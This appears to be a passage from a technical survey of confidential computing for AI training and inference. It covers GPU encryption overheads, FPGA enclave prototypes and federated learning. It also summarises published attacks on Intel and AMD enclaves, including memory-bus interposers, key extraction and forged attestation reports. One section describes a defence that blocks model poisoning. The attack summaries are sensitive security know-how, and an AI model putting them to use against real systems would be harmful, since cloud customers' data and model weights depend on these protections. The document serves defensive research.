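Emulation can account for most of the gap between the 41.6-fold and 1.13-fold slowdowns. Lee and colleagues' unprotected steps took 200 to 800 milliseconds on two GPUs, and somewhat longer on four. Even if GPT-2 XL's step took only 200 milliseconds, a 41.6-fold slowdown means protection added about 8 seconds. Divided among 1,704 operations, that is nearly 5 milliseconds for each chunk of about 11 megabytes.

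NVIDIA's hardware is far faster. Moving 6 gigabytes of gradients at the encrypted rate of 156 gigabytes per second, instead of 185, would add 6–9 milliseconds. Verma and Drean also measured a delay of 10–15 microseconds per exchange, which adds about 2 milliseconds over 142 all-reduces. The total is roughly 10 milliseconds, or at most 5% of GPT-2 XL's training step. This estimate is rough because it combines measurements from different GPUs and leaves out the slower commands from the CPU. But it is hundreds of times smaller than the emulated overhead, so the 41.6× figure should not be used to predict training overhead on Blackwell.

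In the emulation, the slowdown also depended on the form of parallelism. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on two GPUs with fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the rest when needed. Protection made each step 21% longer. With ordinary data parallelism, also on two GPUs, cryptography took over 93% of the running time for both GPT-2 models, which implies a slowdown of at least 14 times. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower overhead of full sharding to the smaller amount of data in each exchange. The number of exchanges is a more likely reason, because full sharding usually moves more data in total but needed only five exchanges per step, compared with 142 for ordinary data parallelism.

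A larger model has more gradients to encrypt, but it also does more arithmetic in each step, so a given delay slows it proportionally less. Memory limits restricted each GPU training GPT-2 XL to one example at a time, so it did little arithmetic between 6-gigabyte gradient exchanges. A larger batch would have reduced the percentage overhead, because gradients take the same space whatever the batch size. Asad and Grunseid's dense model took nearly 14 seconds per step. If the emulation had added 8 seconds to a step that long, training would have slowed by a factor of 1.6 rather than 41.6.

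No study has changed these factors one at a time. Asad and Grunseid split each layer of their dense model across all eight GPUs, partly because a 41-billion-parameter model is too large to train with a full copy on each. Their runs differ from Lee and colleagues' in model size, parallelism and encryption method. Verma and Drean used different models for their H200 and B300 runs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of NVLink encryption either. A cleaner test would train one small model on Blackwell with ordinary data parallelism, then repeat the run with larger buckets and with full sharding. The hardware for this has been available since at least June 2026.

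### Training across several machines

Large training runs need more GPUs than one server holds. Servers normally exchange gradients by GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported in confidential mode. The network card is outside the protected boundary, so the data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the receiving server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU.

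This route brings back the slow encrypted path over PCIe. Lee and colleagues expect CPU encryption to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, but neither they nor Asad and Grunseid measured it. There appears to be no published benchmark of confidential training across machines.

If two servers each hold a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model split across eight GPUs, each GPU has roughly 10 gigabytes of gradients to exchange with its counterpart, at two bytes per gradient. At the 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured over protected PCIe, this would take at least one second, or about 7% of a 14-second step. A 400-gigabit network card, common in AI servers, could move the same data directly in 0.2 seconds. Software could overlap part of the slower transfer with the backward pass. The delay would be longer if the CPUs had to encrypt the data again for the network, or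 if engineers spread individual layers across servers.

TDISP, the protocol for attaching devices directly to a confidential virtual machine, could restore the direct route if both the GPU and the network card supported it. Connecting more GPUs through encrypted NVLink would also avoid the problem. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack encrypts the links among 72 GPUs, so training jobs up to that size would not need the external network, though the largest runs still would.

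### Federated learning and verified fine-tuning

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Hospitals, for example, could each train a copy on their own patient records and send only the updated weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result. The weights can still reveal information about the records, so the hospitals may want the server to run in an enclave. Each hospital can also use an enclave to show that it followed the agreed procedure.

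Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, ran one central server and three participants on four Intel TDX machines. Each test trained a small image model for 100 rounds on the CPUs. Using a statistical model fitted to the results, Casella estimated that TDX added 12.6% to the unprotected time for ResNet-18 and 24.5% for MobileNetV3-Small. Encrypting the network connections added another 7–8%.

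One unusual run raises the MobileNet figure. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, TDX lengthened training from 53 to 76 minutes, or 43%. On the other two datasets it added 16–18%. Casella suggests that TDX may handle MobileNet's operations poorly, but that would not explain why training slowed so much on only one dataset. An overhead of 10–20% fits most of the runs better.

Casella compared these results with earlier ones for SGX, where full protection roughly doubled the training time. Most of that slowdown came from Gramine, a software layer that lets ordinary programs run in SGX. Gramine alone increased ResNet-18's training time on MNIST from 115 to 190 minutes, and turning on SGX added another 7. TDX needs no such layer, which gives it much of its advantage.

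Enclaves can also check a participant's training without hiding it. A dishonest participant may send a manipulated update that damages the shared model, and the central server cannot easily distinguish it from an honest update based on unusual data. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a recorder inside an Arm enclave. The recorder logs which parts of the training program run and how they change important variables, then signs the log. The server accepts an update only if the log matches the expected procedure.

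On a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, recording lengthened training by 9–20% and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server needed at most 6.3 milliseconds to check a log. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the system blocked every attempt to plant hidden behaviour in the model, while some statistical filters let nearly all of them through. But these attacks all involved tampering with the training program or its variables, which the recorder is meant to detect. A participant who runs the correct program on misleading sensor data could still pass the check.

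A similar idea could let a customer check fine-tuning without a protected GPU. AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), runs fine-tuning on ordinary accelerators at full speed and records hashes of intermediate states. A CPU enclave later recomputes parts of the work and compares the results with the hashes. This can show the customer that the provider did the agreed training, but it does not hide the training data from whoever operates the accelerators. The 31- to 70-billion-parameter runs on eight GPUs show that the paper is too pessimistic about mid-sized models when it calls it impractical to train modern large models on a single machine, let alone inside its enclave.

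## FPGA enclaves and encryption engines built as prototypes

CPU and GPU makers build an enclave's circuits into the chip. Customers can load their own circuits onto an FPGA, so engineers can add an enclave to one that left the factory without it. They have done this in research prototypes for neural-network accelerators, small embedded processors and the link between a server and an ordinary GPU.

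### A circuit that arrives at run time

A cloud FPGA holds logic from both the cloud company and the customer. The company's interface logic, called the shell, stays permanently loaded on part of the chip. The shell connects the chip to PCIe and memory, loads the customer's bitstream into the remaining area, and stops faulty designs from damaging the hardware. All of the customer's data passes through the shell, so a dishonest cloud company could use it to read the data or load an altered circuit that leaks the data. Attestation therefore has to cover the circuit as well as any software.

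A company that sells accelerators may want to keep the bitstream secret so that customers and the cloud company cannot copy the design. FPGA makers already offer bitstream encryption, in which the owner stores an AES key in the chip and the chip decrypts the bitstream internally. *Salus* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that this suits clouds poorly because it assumes that one organisation designs the circuit, handles the chip before deployment and uses it afterwards. In a cloud, a key installed for one developer would keep others from using the chip, and a customer who held the key could decrypt the developer's design. An AES key is also unsuitable for attestation to strangers, since anyone who can check a message with a shared key can also forge one.

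Seven of the 51 accelerator enclaves in Wang and colleagues' survey target FPGAs. All of these except ShEF rely on a CPU enclave.

### ShEF, from device key to patient data

Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis (2021), in *ShEF*, designed an enclave that trusts neither the CPU, the shell nor the memory chips. Suppose an AI company sells an accelerator design to the hospital, which rents an FPGA to run it. The process then has six steps:

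1. The manufacturer burns an AES key into each chip. It also creates a private signing key for the device, places it in the firmware of the chip's security processor, and encrypts the firmware with the AES key. It publishes the matching public key.
2. The AI company connects its accelerator to the Shield, a circuit that encrypts everything entering or leaving. It puts a secret Shield key into the design and encrypts the finished bitstream with a separate bitstream key.
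3. When the hospital rents the FPGA, the chip resets and decrypts its firmware. The firmware hashes the security kernel, a small program that runs on its own processor, and signs the hash with the device key. From the result it derives an attestation key for this kernel on this chip.
4. The AI company sends the kernel a random number. The kernel returns a signed report containing that number, its own hash and a hash of the encrypted bitstream. The AI company checks the signatures against the manufacturer's public key, and the kernel's hash against a public list.
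5. If everything matches, the AI company sends the bitstream key over an encrypted channel. The kernel decrypts the bitstream inside the chip and loads it next to the shell.
6. The AI company creates a data key and sends the hospital two copies over a secure connection, one of them encrypted with the Shield key. The hospital encrypts its records with the readable copy and forwards the other to the FPGA, where only the Shield can open it.

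The kernel keeps running afterwards and monitors the chip's programming and debugging ports. The host CPU relays every message but cannot read any of the secrets.

This arrangement hides the records from the cloud company but not from the AI company, which created the data key and could decrypt any ciphertext it obtained. ShEF's threat model treats the developer as trusted. All customers also receive the same bitstream, which contains the Shield key. An attacker who extracted that key from one chip could decrypt the data keys of every customer whose traffic they had recorded.

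ShEF protects memory more strictly than NVIDIA does, since NVIDIA assumes that the H100's sealed package is enough. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BOLT*, make the same assumption about the Xilinx FPGA that runs their private key-value database. Zhao and colleagues, who designed ShEF, reject it for cloud FPGAs because memory traffic passes through the shell, which is the cloud company's own logic on the same chip. A sealed package protects that traffic from physical probing but not from the shell.

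### The Shield's settings and their cost

The developer configures the Shield separately for each region of memory, with settings that include the block size, the number of encryption engines, the size of an on-chip buffer for decrypted data, and whether to use replay protection. Each block has a 16-byte tag computed from its ciphertext and address. With replay protection, the tag is also computed from a counter for that block. The Shield keeps these counters on the chip, so it needs no hash tree, like MGX.

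In one example, the DNNWeaver accelerator ran LeNet, a very small network for recognising handwritten digits. The accelerator reads the weights in long runs and never changes them, so they used 4,096-byte blocks without counters. It reads and rewrites the intermediate results in small pieces, so they used 64-byte blocks with counters. These results occupied about 1 megabyte, or 16,384 blocks, and their counters took 16 kilobytes, or one byte each. A one-byte counter returns to its starting value after 256 writes, so a long-running service would need larger counters or regular key changes.

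Zhao and colleagues measured five accelerators on Amazon's F1 cloud FPGAs. The 2022 conference version adds a secure storage application. Each slowdown below is relative to the same accelerator without the Shield, and the ranges cover different AES settings.

| Accelerator | Memory use | Slowdown | Share of the FPGA's lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolution layer | Long runs, in batches | 1.20–1.35× | 11% |
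| Digit recognition | Long runs, no batches | 1.85–3.15× | 3.3% |
| Image transformation | Scattered 64-byte reads | 1.41–2.22× | 11% |
| LeNet on DNNWeaver | Long runs and small rewrites | 3.20–3.83× | 7.1% |
| Bitcoin mining | Almost none | Close to 1× | 1.4% |

LeNet, the only complete neural network among these accelerators, slowed the most, mainly because of authentication rather than encryption. DNNWeaver had to wait for the authentication tag on each 4,096-byte block of weights before requesting more, and the tag method, HMAC, processes each block in sequence. Zhao and colleagues replaced HMAC with PMAC, which can process parts of a block in parallel. This reduced the best slowdown from 3.20 to 2.31 times, which is still a 57% loss of throughput. The PMAC circuit used 10,180 lookup tables, compared with 3,926 for HMAC. GuardNN's FPGA prototype lost at most 3.1% of its throughput, but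 it did not check tags.

Zhao and colleagues tested ShEF's speed and its boot process on different machines. Amazon does not let customers replace its boot process, so the researchers ran the full procedure, including booting and attestation, on an Ultra96, a small development board with a related Xilinx chip. Booting took 5.1 seconds from power-on until the bitstream had loaded. For the speed tests, they used Amazon's FPGAs and assumed that boot and attestation had succeeded. A cloud company could offer ShEF on existing chips if the FPGA maker installed the device keys and the cloud company adopted the security kernel.

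### Letting a CPU enclave vouch for the FPGA

A CPU enclave can already prove its identity to a remote customer, so several designs use one to check the FPGA. *SGX-FPGA* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2021) extends an SGX enclave to an attached FPGA. A monitor circuit on the FPGA encrypts the traffic between the two, using keys derived from tiny manufacturing differences in the chip (a physical unclonable function). Zou and colleagues object that the enclave then needs a database of the responses expected from that particular chip, whereas a cloud customer wants a design that runs on any available chip. They also object that no single attestation report covers all the components, so checking one is not enough for the customer to upload data safely.

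SGX-FPGA's encrypted channel also appears to be slow. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) compares the published overheads of ten such systems and lists SGX-FPGA's as about 0.06 milliseconds per kilobyte. At that rate, the channel carries about 17 megabytes per second, and loading the 14 gigabytes of weights in Llama 2 7B would take about 14 minutes.

In Salus, the enclave creates a new secret for each deployment and writes it directly into the finished bitstream. This avoids recompiling the circuit, which is slow and would require the developer's source code. The enclave then encrypts the bitstream so that only the FPGA can decrypt it. The shell loads the encrypted bitstream but cannot read it. To check the result, the enclave sends a challenge that the new circuit can answer only if it holds the secret.

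The answer authenticates the whole circuit because loading a partial bitstream overwrites every cell in the customer's area of the FPGA, including unused cells, so no part of an older circuit can remain. The shell cannot put the secret in a false circuit either, because it never has access to the unencrypted bitstream.

That argument fails if the shell can read the circuit back out of the chip after loading. Current FPGAs have a port for this, so Salus needs the FPGA maker to supply a version of the loading logic with reading disabled. Salus also checks the circuit only when it is loaded, so it does not detect a later replacement.

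Booting Salus took 18.1 seconds. El-Hadedy lists its slowdown on the FPGA as 1.00–1.05 times, far below ShEF's, but the two figures cover different work, because Salus protects the bitstream and the accelerator's registers, while developers must encrypt memory themselves. Encrypting memory for a neural network would add overhead like the Shield's. Zou and colleagues report that their applications ran up to 15.6 times faster than in a CPU enclave, mainly because an accelerator is faster than a CPU.

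The main trade-off between ShEF and Salus is between trusting the CPU and keeping a developer's server available. ShEF does not depend on the CPU, so a flaw in SGX does not affect it, but the developer has to run a server that takes part in every deployment. Salus does not involve the developer in deployment, but a broken CPU enclave also exposes the FPGA's secret.

### FPGAs with a processor on the same chip

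Many smaller FPGAs share a chip with Arm processor cores, and engineers use them in vehicles, factories and other places outside data centres. *SoK: Trusted Execution in SoC-FPGAs* (Perkins, Macht and colleagues, 2025) identifies 27 studies of enclaves on such chips. Fifteen each serve one kind of application, and nine concentrate on particular features, such as secure booting. Only two offer a general framework, and one applies an existing framework. The survey excluded work on proprietary platforms, so it probably understates industry activity.

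The designs differ in which half of the chip they trust. *T-Edge (2024)* puts a controller in TrustZone, the protected mode of Arm processors, to control who can load circuits or communicate with them. Armanuzzaman, Sadeghi and Zhao (2024), in *Building Your Own Trusted Execution Environments Using FPGA*, instead distrust the software on the Arm cores and build small processors out of FPGA logic to run the sensitive programs. Mao and Chang (2025), in *TPM2.0-Supported Runtime Customizable TEE on FPGA-SoC with User-Controllable vTPM*, keep TrustZone but have software on the user's own computer record each circuit that the chip loads or runs. Their threat model excludes physical attacks, which is a limitation for devices that an attacker can pick up.

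WADJET addresses the narrower problem of malicious accelerator settings. Software starts an accelerator by writing settings into its registers, such as where to find the inputs and where to put the result, and the accelerator runs with whatever settings are there. An attacker who controls the driver can therefore send private results to the wrong place by changing a single address, even when the driver is authorized to use the accelerator.

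In El-Hadedy's design, a separate computer approves each job by encrypting its complete list of 12 register writes together with a sequence number. The processor can reach the accelerator only through a gate in the FPGA logic. The gate decrypts the list into a holding area, checks its authentication tag, and checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before. If both checks pass, the gate records the new number and then writes the registers. A failed check leaves the accelerator untouched, and an old job cannot run twice.

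Checking the whole job prevents an attack that checking each write separately does not. In a software model, El-Hadedy combined the first writes from one approved job with the remaining writes from another. With a tag on each write, the accelerator accepted all of them, and 8,000 of 11,000 attempts started a job that nobody had approved. The whole-job check released none of the combined jobs. A formal proof, which a program checked in about 15 seconds, shows that the gate's logic writes nothing without a valid tag, assuming the cipher circuit checks tags correctly.

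El-Hadedy then tested the gate on a Zynq-7020, a small FPGA, with the matrix multiplications of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. The weights and intermediate values were fixed copies taken from the model. One pass through the model needs 210 jobs. The gate let all 21,000 approved jobs through and stopped all 14,700 jobs that El-Hadedy had changed or sent a second time. It used 3,965 lookup tables and added about 10 microseconds to each job, or 0.5–1.4% of the accelerator's running time.

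That figure leaves out the time the approving computer needs to encrypt a job and send it over the network, which El-Hadedy did not measure. The jobs took about 0.7 or 2.1 milliseconds, so an extra millisecond of waiting per job would slow the model by roughly half or more, unless the approvals arrived in advance. WADJET also does not protect the data in memory, so an attacker could read or replace the inputs without changing the job.

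### A controller in front of an ordinary GPU

Clouds still have many GPUs without a confidential mode. A security controller outside the GPU can protect them by encrypting traffic before it reaches the untrusted server. HETEE, a 2020 design, applies this approach to a whole rack. Its GPUs sit in a tamper-resistant box, and servers reach them through a central controller that Zhao and colleagues describe as a dedicated FPGA. HETEE does not need a CPU enclave, but it requires special PCIe switching equipment, and applications must send data through HETEE's own interface.

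*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller designed to work with existing servers and software. It is built on an Intel Agilex 7 FPGA between the server's PCIe slot and the accelerator. A module in the confidential virtual machine's operating system encrypts outgoing data and places it in a bounce buffer, much as NVIDIA's driver does. The FPGA decrypts the data and passes it to the GPU, then encrypts the results on their way back. Neither the application nor the GPU's driver needs to change.

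The FPGA sorts PCIe packets by sender, destination, type and address, and blocks any that do not come from the authorised virtual machine. It decrypts and checks packets that carry prompts, weights or results. It checks but does not decrypt commands that contain nothing secret, and it passes on routine signals such as interrupts. When a task ends, it resets the accelerator to clear its memory.

Data travels unencrypted between the FPGA and the GPU, so Wang, Tang and colleagues propose sealing both in a case with pressure and temperature sensors. The attestation report includes the sensors' readings. On cards like NVIDIA's T4, the case also has to protect the memory, which is in separate chips on the board. Older GPUs may be unable to prove their identity, in which case the design falls back on weaker, software-based attestation.

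The prototype worked with three NVIDIA GPUs, a GPU from Enflame and an accelerator from Tenstorrent. On an A100, it added 0.05–0.71% to the time Llama 2 7B took to answer single requests, and up to 5.67% when the GPU processed 48 requests together. The paper reports a range of 0.05–5.67% across all its measures, but its results include a 6.13% longer wait for the first token. Performance depended heavily on software tuning. An early version, in which the virtual machine and the FPGA exchanged messages for every small piece of data, was about nine times slower.

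ccAI's overhead rose from 0.68% at full PCIe link speed to 4.55% at half speed, although Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that a slower link does not raise it. They also argue that ccAI adds less overhead than the H100's confidential mode, for which they cite latency overheads above 20%. Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses of only 4–8% for the same model on an H100. But a fixed delay adds proportionally less overhead on the slower A100, so the two sets of results do not show which method has the lower overhead.

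### Speed and area of the encryption engines

Papers on the prototypes report chip usage more consistently than encryption speed. Most of the following figures come from El-Hadedy's comparison.

| Prototype | What it protects | Lookup tables | Memory blocks | Reported cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADJET | Commands only | 3,965 | 0 | About 10 microseconds per job |
| ShEF, smallest Shield | Commands and small data | 12,423 | 0 | Almost none |
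| Salus | Bitstream and registers | 27,667 | 88 | 1.00–1.05× |
| SGX-FPGA | Traffic with a CPU enclave | 169,664 | 334 | About 0.06 milliseconds per kilobyte |
| ccAI | All PCIe traffic of an accelerator | 218,600 | 630 | Up to about 6% added latency |

ccAI's total counts Intel's lookup tables, which differ from the Xilinx ones in the other rows. Its AES-GCM encryption and checking circuits take 175,500 of them, or 80%. Wang, Tang and colleagues do not report how many gigabytes per second these circuits can process. The language-model tests do not reveal it either, because the weights stay on the GPU and little data crosses the link.

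An AES circuit that accepts a new 16-byte block on every clock cycle processes 4 gigabytes per second at 250 megahertz, a realistic clock speed for an FPGA. A CPU core with special AES instructions is faster. Asad and Grunseid, and separately Verma and Drean, measured 10–15 gigabytes per second for large transfers to protected GPUs, with one core doing the encryption. An FPGA would need three or four AES circuits to match that core, and eight to fill the A100's PCIe link at about 32 gigabytes per second. It would also need enough circuits to compute the authentication tags at the same rate.

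An FPGA engine therefore makes sense where no CPU core can do the job, rather than as a faster replacement for one. ccAI is a good example, since an A100 cannot decrypt PCIe traffic by itself. The CPU still has to encrypt everything it sends, and Wang, Tang and colleagues use its AES instructions for this, assigning extra cores when needed. The slow encrypted transfers that Asad and Grunseid found would therefore remain even with an FPGA at the GPU's end of the link, a problem that TDISP addresses directly.

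These AES circuits are far too slow to encrypt a GPU's own memory. An H100 reads more than 3,000 gigabytes per second, so it would need about 750 of them. NVLink is difficult to protect because a controller like ccAI's has to recognise the sender and address of each packet. Wang, Tang and colleagues say they could support other links only if those links' packet formats were public. Their prototype serves only one accelerator, so it cannot yet protect a model that spans several GPUs.

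### Language models on the prototypes

ccAI has run large language models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 83-billion-parameter Babel, both compressed to fit on one A100. The GPU did all the computing, and the FPGA only encrypted and filtered traffic. WADJET did run a language model's matrix multiplications on the FPGA, but the model was small and its data unprotected. None of these prototypes has run a large language model inside an FPGA enclave that also encrypts its memory. LeNet is the largest complete network that ShEF's authors tested.

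Speed, not memory capacity, probably explains this gap. Each of Amazon's F1 FPGAs has 64 gigabytes of memory, and Llama 2 7B needs 14 for its weights. But decoding reads all the weights again at each step, which would take almost 0.9 seconds per token for a single user with four AES circuits running at 4 gigabytes per second each. Generating five tokens per second would take about 18 circuits and memory fast enough to supply them. Serving several users together would let them share each read, and storing the weights in fewer bits would make each read shorter. Both methods also help on a GPU, which does not have to decrypt its weights at every step.

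## Attacks demonstrated on enclaves and shared FPGAs

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the main CPU enclaves in commercial servers. Some attacks require opening the server and inserting a small circuit board, while others require only control of the host's software, which every cloud operator has. AMD has patched many of the software flaws in its processors, but neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix the physical weakness in chips already sold.

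### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Server chips encrypt memory with AES-XTS or a similar mode that uses no version number, so writing the same 16 bytes to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. An attacker watching the memory bus can't decrypt the ciphertext but can recognise when it repeats. If a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address, only two ciphertexts ever appear there, and an attacker who once learns which is which can read every later answer.

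This method fails when the data could take too many values, as with a page of text. It works on signing keys because signing software processes secret data a few bits at a time. Each signature in the common ECDSA scheme uses a secret one-time number, and the software uses each group of bits in that number to select an entry from a small table. A four-bit group selects from 16 entries, so an attacker who recognises the chosen entry by its ciphertext learns those four bits. An attacker who recovers the whole number can calculate the private key from the signature.

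In the 2020 paper *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped the memory bus and recorded which addresses an enclave used, since addresses travel unencrypted. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built equipment for tapping memory from secondhand parts for under $1,000, and they cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment.

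WireTap, an earlier version of the TEE.fail attack, worked on older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes a passive interposer, a board that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. The researchers used it to extract an SGX attestation key. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to TDX. Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's key from a single signing operation.

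They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. A feature of these chips hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an attacker can still read it on the memory wires. The signing software came from OpenSSL, a widely used library, and was constant-time code, meaning its running time does not depend on the secret. This did not protect the keys, because the attack relies on repeated ciphertext values rather than timing.

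### Redirected and dropped writes

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, alters memory traffic instead of recording it. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts. Later, the attacker switches it so that an address the attacker is allowed to use leads to the same place in memory as one belonging to the enclave. According to The Hacker News (2025), this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or put old contents back.

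The same team had created such duplicates in 2024 by making a memory module report twice its real size. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes that check for duplicates when the server starts, but these cannot detect one that appears later.

DDRop, from September 2026, is simpler in principle. The board drops some of the processor's writes, so old encrypted data stays in memory and the processor later reads it as current. Server enclaves are vulnerable to this because they lack replay protection (The Hacker News, 2026).

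| Attack | Memory | Enclaves affected | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key, and a signing key from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | Not given | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Processor accepts old data |

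Published estimates of how long TEE.fail takes range from three to about 15 minutes. The lower estimate is from Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and the higher is from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Neither includes the time needed to build the equipment or learn to use it. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, which the server's owner can do.

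### How one stolen key harms other users

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation keys. Anyone who has this key can sign a report, even on a computer without an enclave, stating that any program is running in a genuine enclave. The researchers took the key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest rating, so a customer who required fully patched hardware would still have accepted the forged report.

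An attacker can therefore deceive a victim who has never used the attacked machine. If the hospital checks a forged report and finds the expected measurements, it will send its patient records to the attacker's ordinary server. An AI company could also accept the same report and release the key to its weights.

Some systems are even more exposed because all their enclaves share a secret. Chuang and colleagues examined Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs in SGX. Every participating machine stores the same master key, so an attacker who breaks into one enclave can read confidential data across the whole network.

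The forgery also defeated the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential mode. The GPU signs its own report, but the customer relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to connect that report to the GPU in use. An attacker with a forged Intel report can run different software in its place. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from a protected GPU in another computer as if it came from their own GPU. They ran a language-model service and a notebook server without protection, and both passed NVIDIA's check. They did not extract a key from the GPU or read the memory inside its package.

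Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's certificate ties a key to the identification number of one chip, so every report forged with a stolen key carries the number of the chip that the attacker broke. Customers who accept only a known list of chips, rather than any genuine Intel processor, are therefore safe from keys stolen from other chips.

### Why Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks

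Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised protection against memory bus interposition attacks. In a notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) cites a 2021 paper in which it described the limits of AES-XTS, and declines to list the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends that position to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

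The exclusion stems from Intel's decision to give up the original SGX's changing ciphertexts so that enclaves could use more memory. Chuang and colleagues say the limit rose from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights needs about 140 gigabytes, so the older design could not have held it. Intel also told them that no microcode update (a change to the processor's internal instructions) can alter the encryption circuit.

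As a partial remedy, Intel offers a mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 chips that adds integrity tags to memory. Intel says this helps against attacks that duplicate addresses, such as Battering RAM. The tags do not stop an attacker from recognising repeated ciphertexts. They probably would not detect a dropped write either, because the old data still matches its old tag.

The vendors' position is consistent, but it leaves customers to find out for themselves who can touch the machine.

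### Software attacks on confidential virtual machines

An operator who controls the hypervisor can attack without opening the server. Most of the recent examples concern SEV-SNP, and several work because AMD's security processor, which sets up the protection, depends on parts of the chip that the host still configures.

*RMPocalypse* (2025) describes an attack on the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The host interferes while the chip is still filling in the table, before the table can protect anything. The paper reports that the attack affects every processor generation that supports SEV-SNP. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed how the chip's internal network routes memory requests, so that the security processor treated setup as complete when it was not. They could then read and write a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation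 report. Tom's Hardware reports a 100% success rate.

Two other 2026 attacks also manipulated the security processor. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) redirected its memory accesses so that it wrote values chosen by the attacker. *Staleus* (2026) describes a way to make the security processor and the main cores read different versions of the same memory, letting the host forge the records that protect a virtual machine.

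StackWarp exploits the main cores instead. Processors often run two programs on one core, and AMD's have a circuit that tracks each program's stack, where the program stores return addresses and temporary data. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, in *StackWarp*, found that the host could interfere with this circuit while running on the same core as a protected program, and so shift that program's stack. According to The Hacker News (2026), they recovered an RSA key from one faulty signature and bypassed a login password. The attack made the protected machine's own code misbehave, so the host never had to decrypt the machine's memory.

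| Made public | Attack on SEV-SNP | What the host gains | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | RMPocalypse | Access to protected machines | Firmware update |
| January 2026 | StackWarp | Control of programs inside the machine | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| April 2026 | Fabricked | Memory access and forged reports | Firmware update |
| May 2026 | BadFuse | Forged reports on first-generation chips | No action |
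| November 2026 | Mior | Memory access and forged reports | Firmware dated August 2026, with platform updates planned for December |
| November 2026 | Skyfall | Read access to memory | Microcode dated August 2026, with platform updates planned for November |

Patches work better here than against a memory tap because the attestation report includes the firmware and microcode versions. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the minimum microcode version for each processor, and a customer can refuse to send data to a server that reports an older one. But the customer has to update the minimum version they accept after every disclosure, and the cloud company has to install the patch. For Mior and Skyfall, installing the patch depends partly on server makers.

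BadFuse undermines the version check itself. Every SEV-SNP processor contains a secret root seed, from which it derives a different signing key for each firmware version by repeated hashing:

seed for version v − 1 = hash(seed for version v)

A hash cannot be reversed, so someone who breaks old firmware should be unable to work out the key for a newer version. The scheme fails if the root seed leaks, because every other key is derived from it. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP, without physical access. They ran their own code on the security processor by using a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. The chip stores the seed in fuses, which are one-time switches. It blocked programs from reading these fuses but not from changing them, and the effects of those changes revealed the seed.

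AMD replied that it saw no need to act because the attack starts with a flaw that was already public. This is a weak answer, because AMD introduced versioned keys so that a break of old firmware would not endanger customers who require new firmware. AMD did publish a separate notice on the first step of the attack, which also affects some workstation processors. The demonstration covers only Milan, so a customer can avoid the problem by insisting on a later generation.

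The measurement taken at startup does not cover the tables a host gives each virtual machine to describe its hardware. These tables can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs. Shen and Qin cite work from 2025 in which a host exploited this gap to insert its own code through the tables.

One group at ETH Zurich wrote at least three of the AMD papers, so the long list of attacks on AMD partly reflects what a few researchers chose to study and does not prove that TDX is safer. TDX has also had software attacks, including TDXdown and Heckler in 2024, which Unmitigated Risk lists in a timeline.

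### What a host or neighbour can observe

Some attacks infer secrets from a program's behaviour rather than reading them directly. *TDXRay* (2026) is a set of tools for finding out what a host can still see of a TDX virtual machine. It traces which parts of memory a program uses, down to a single 64-byte line.

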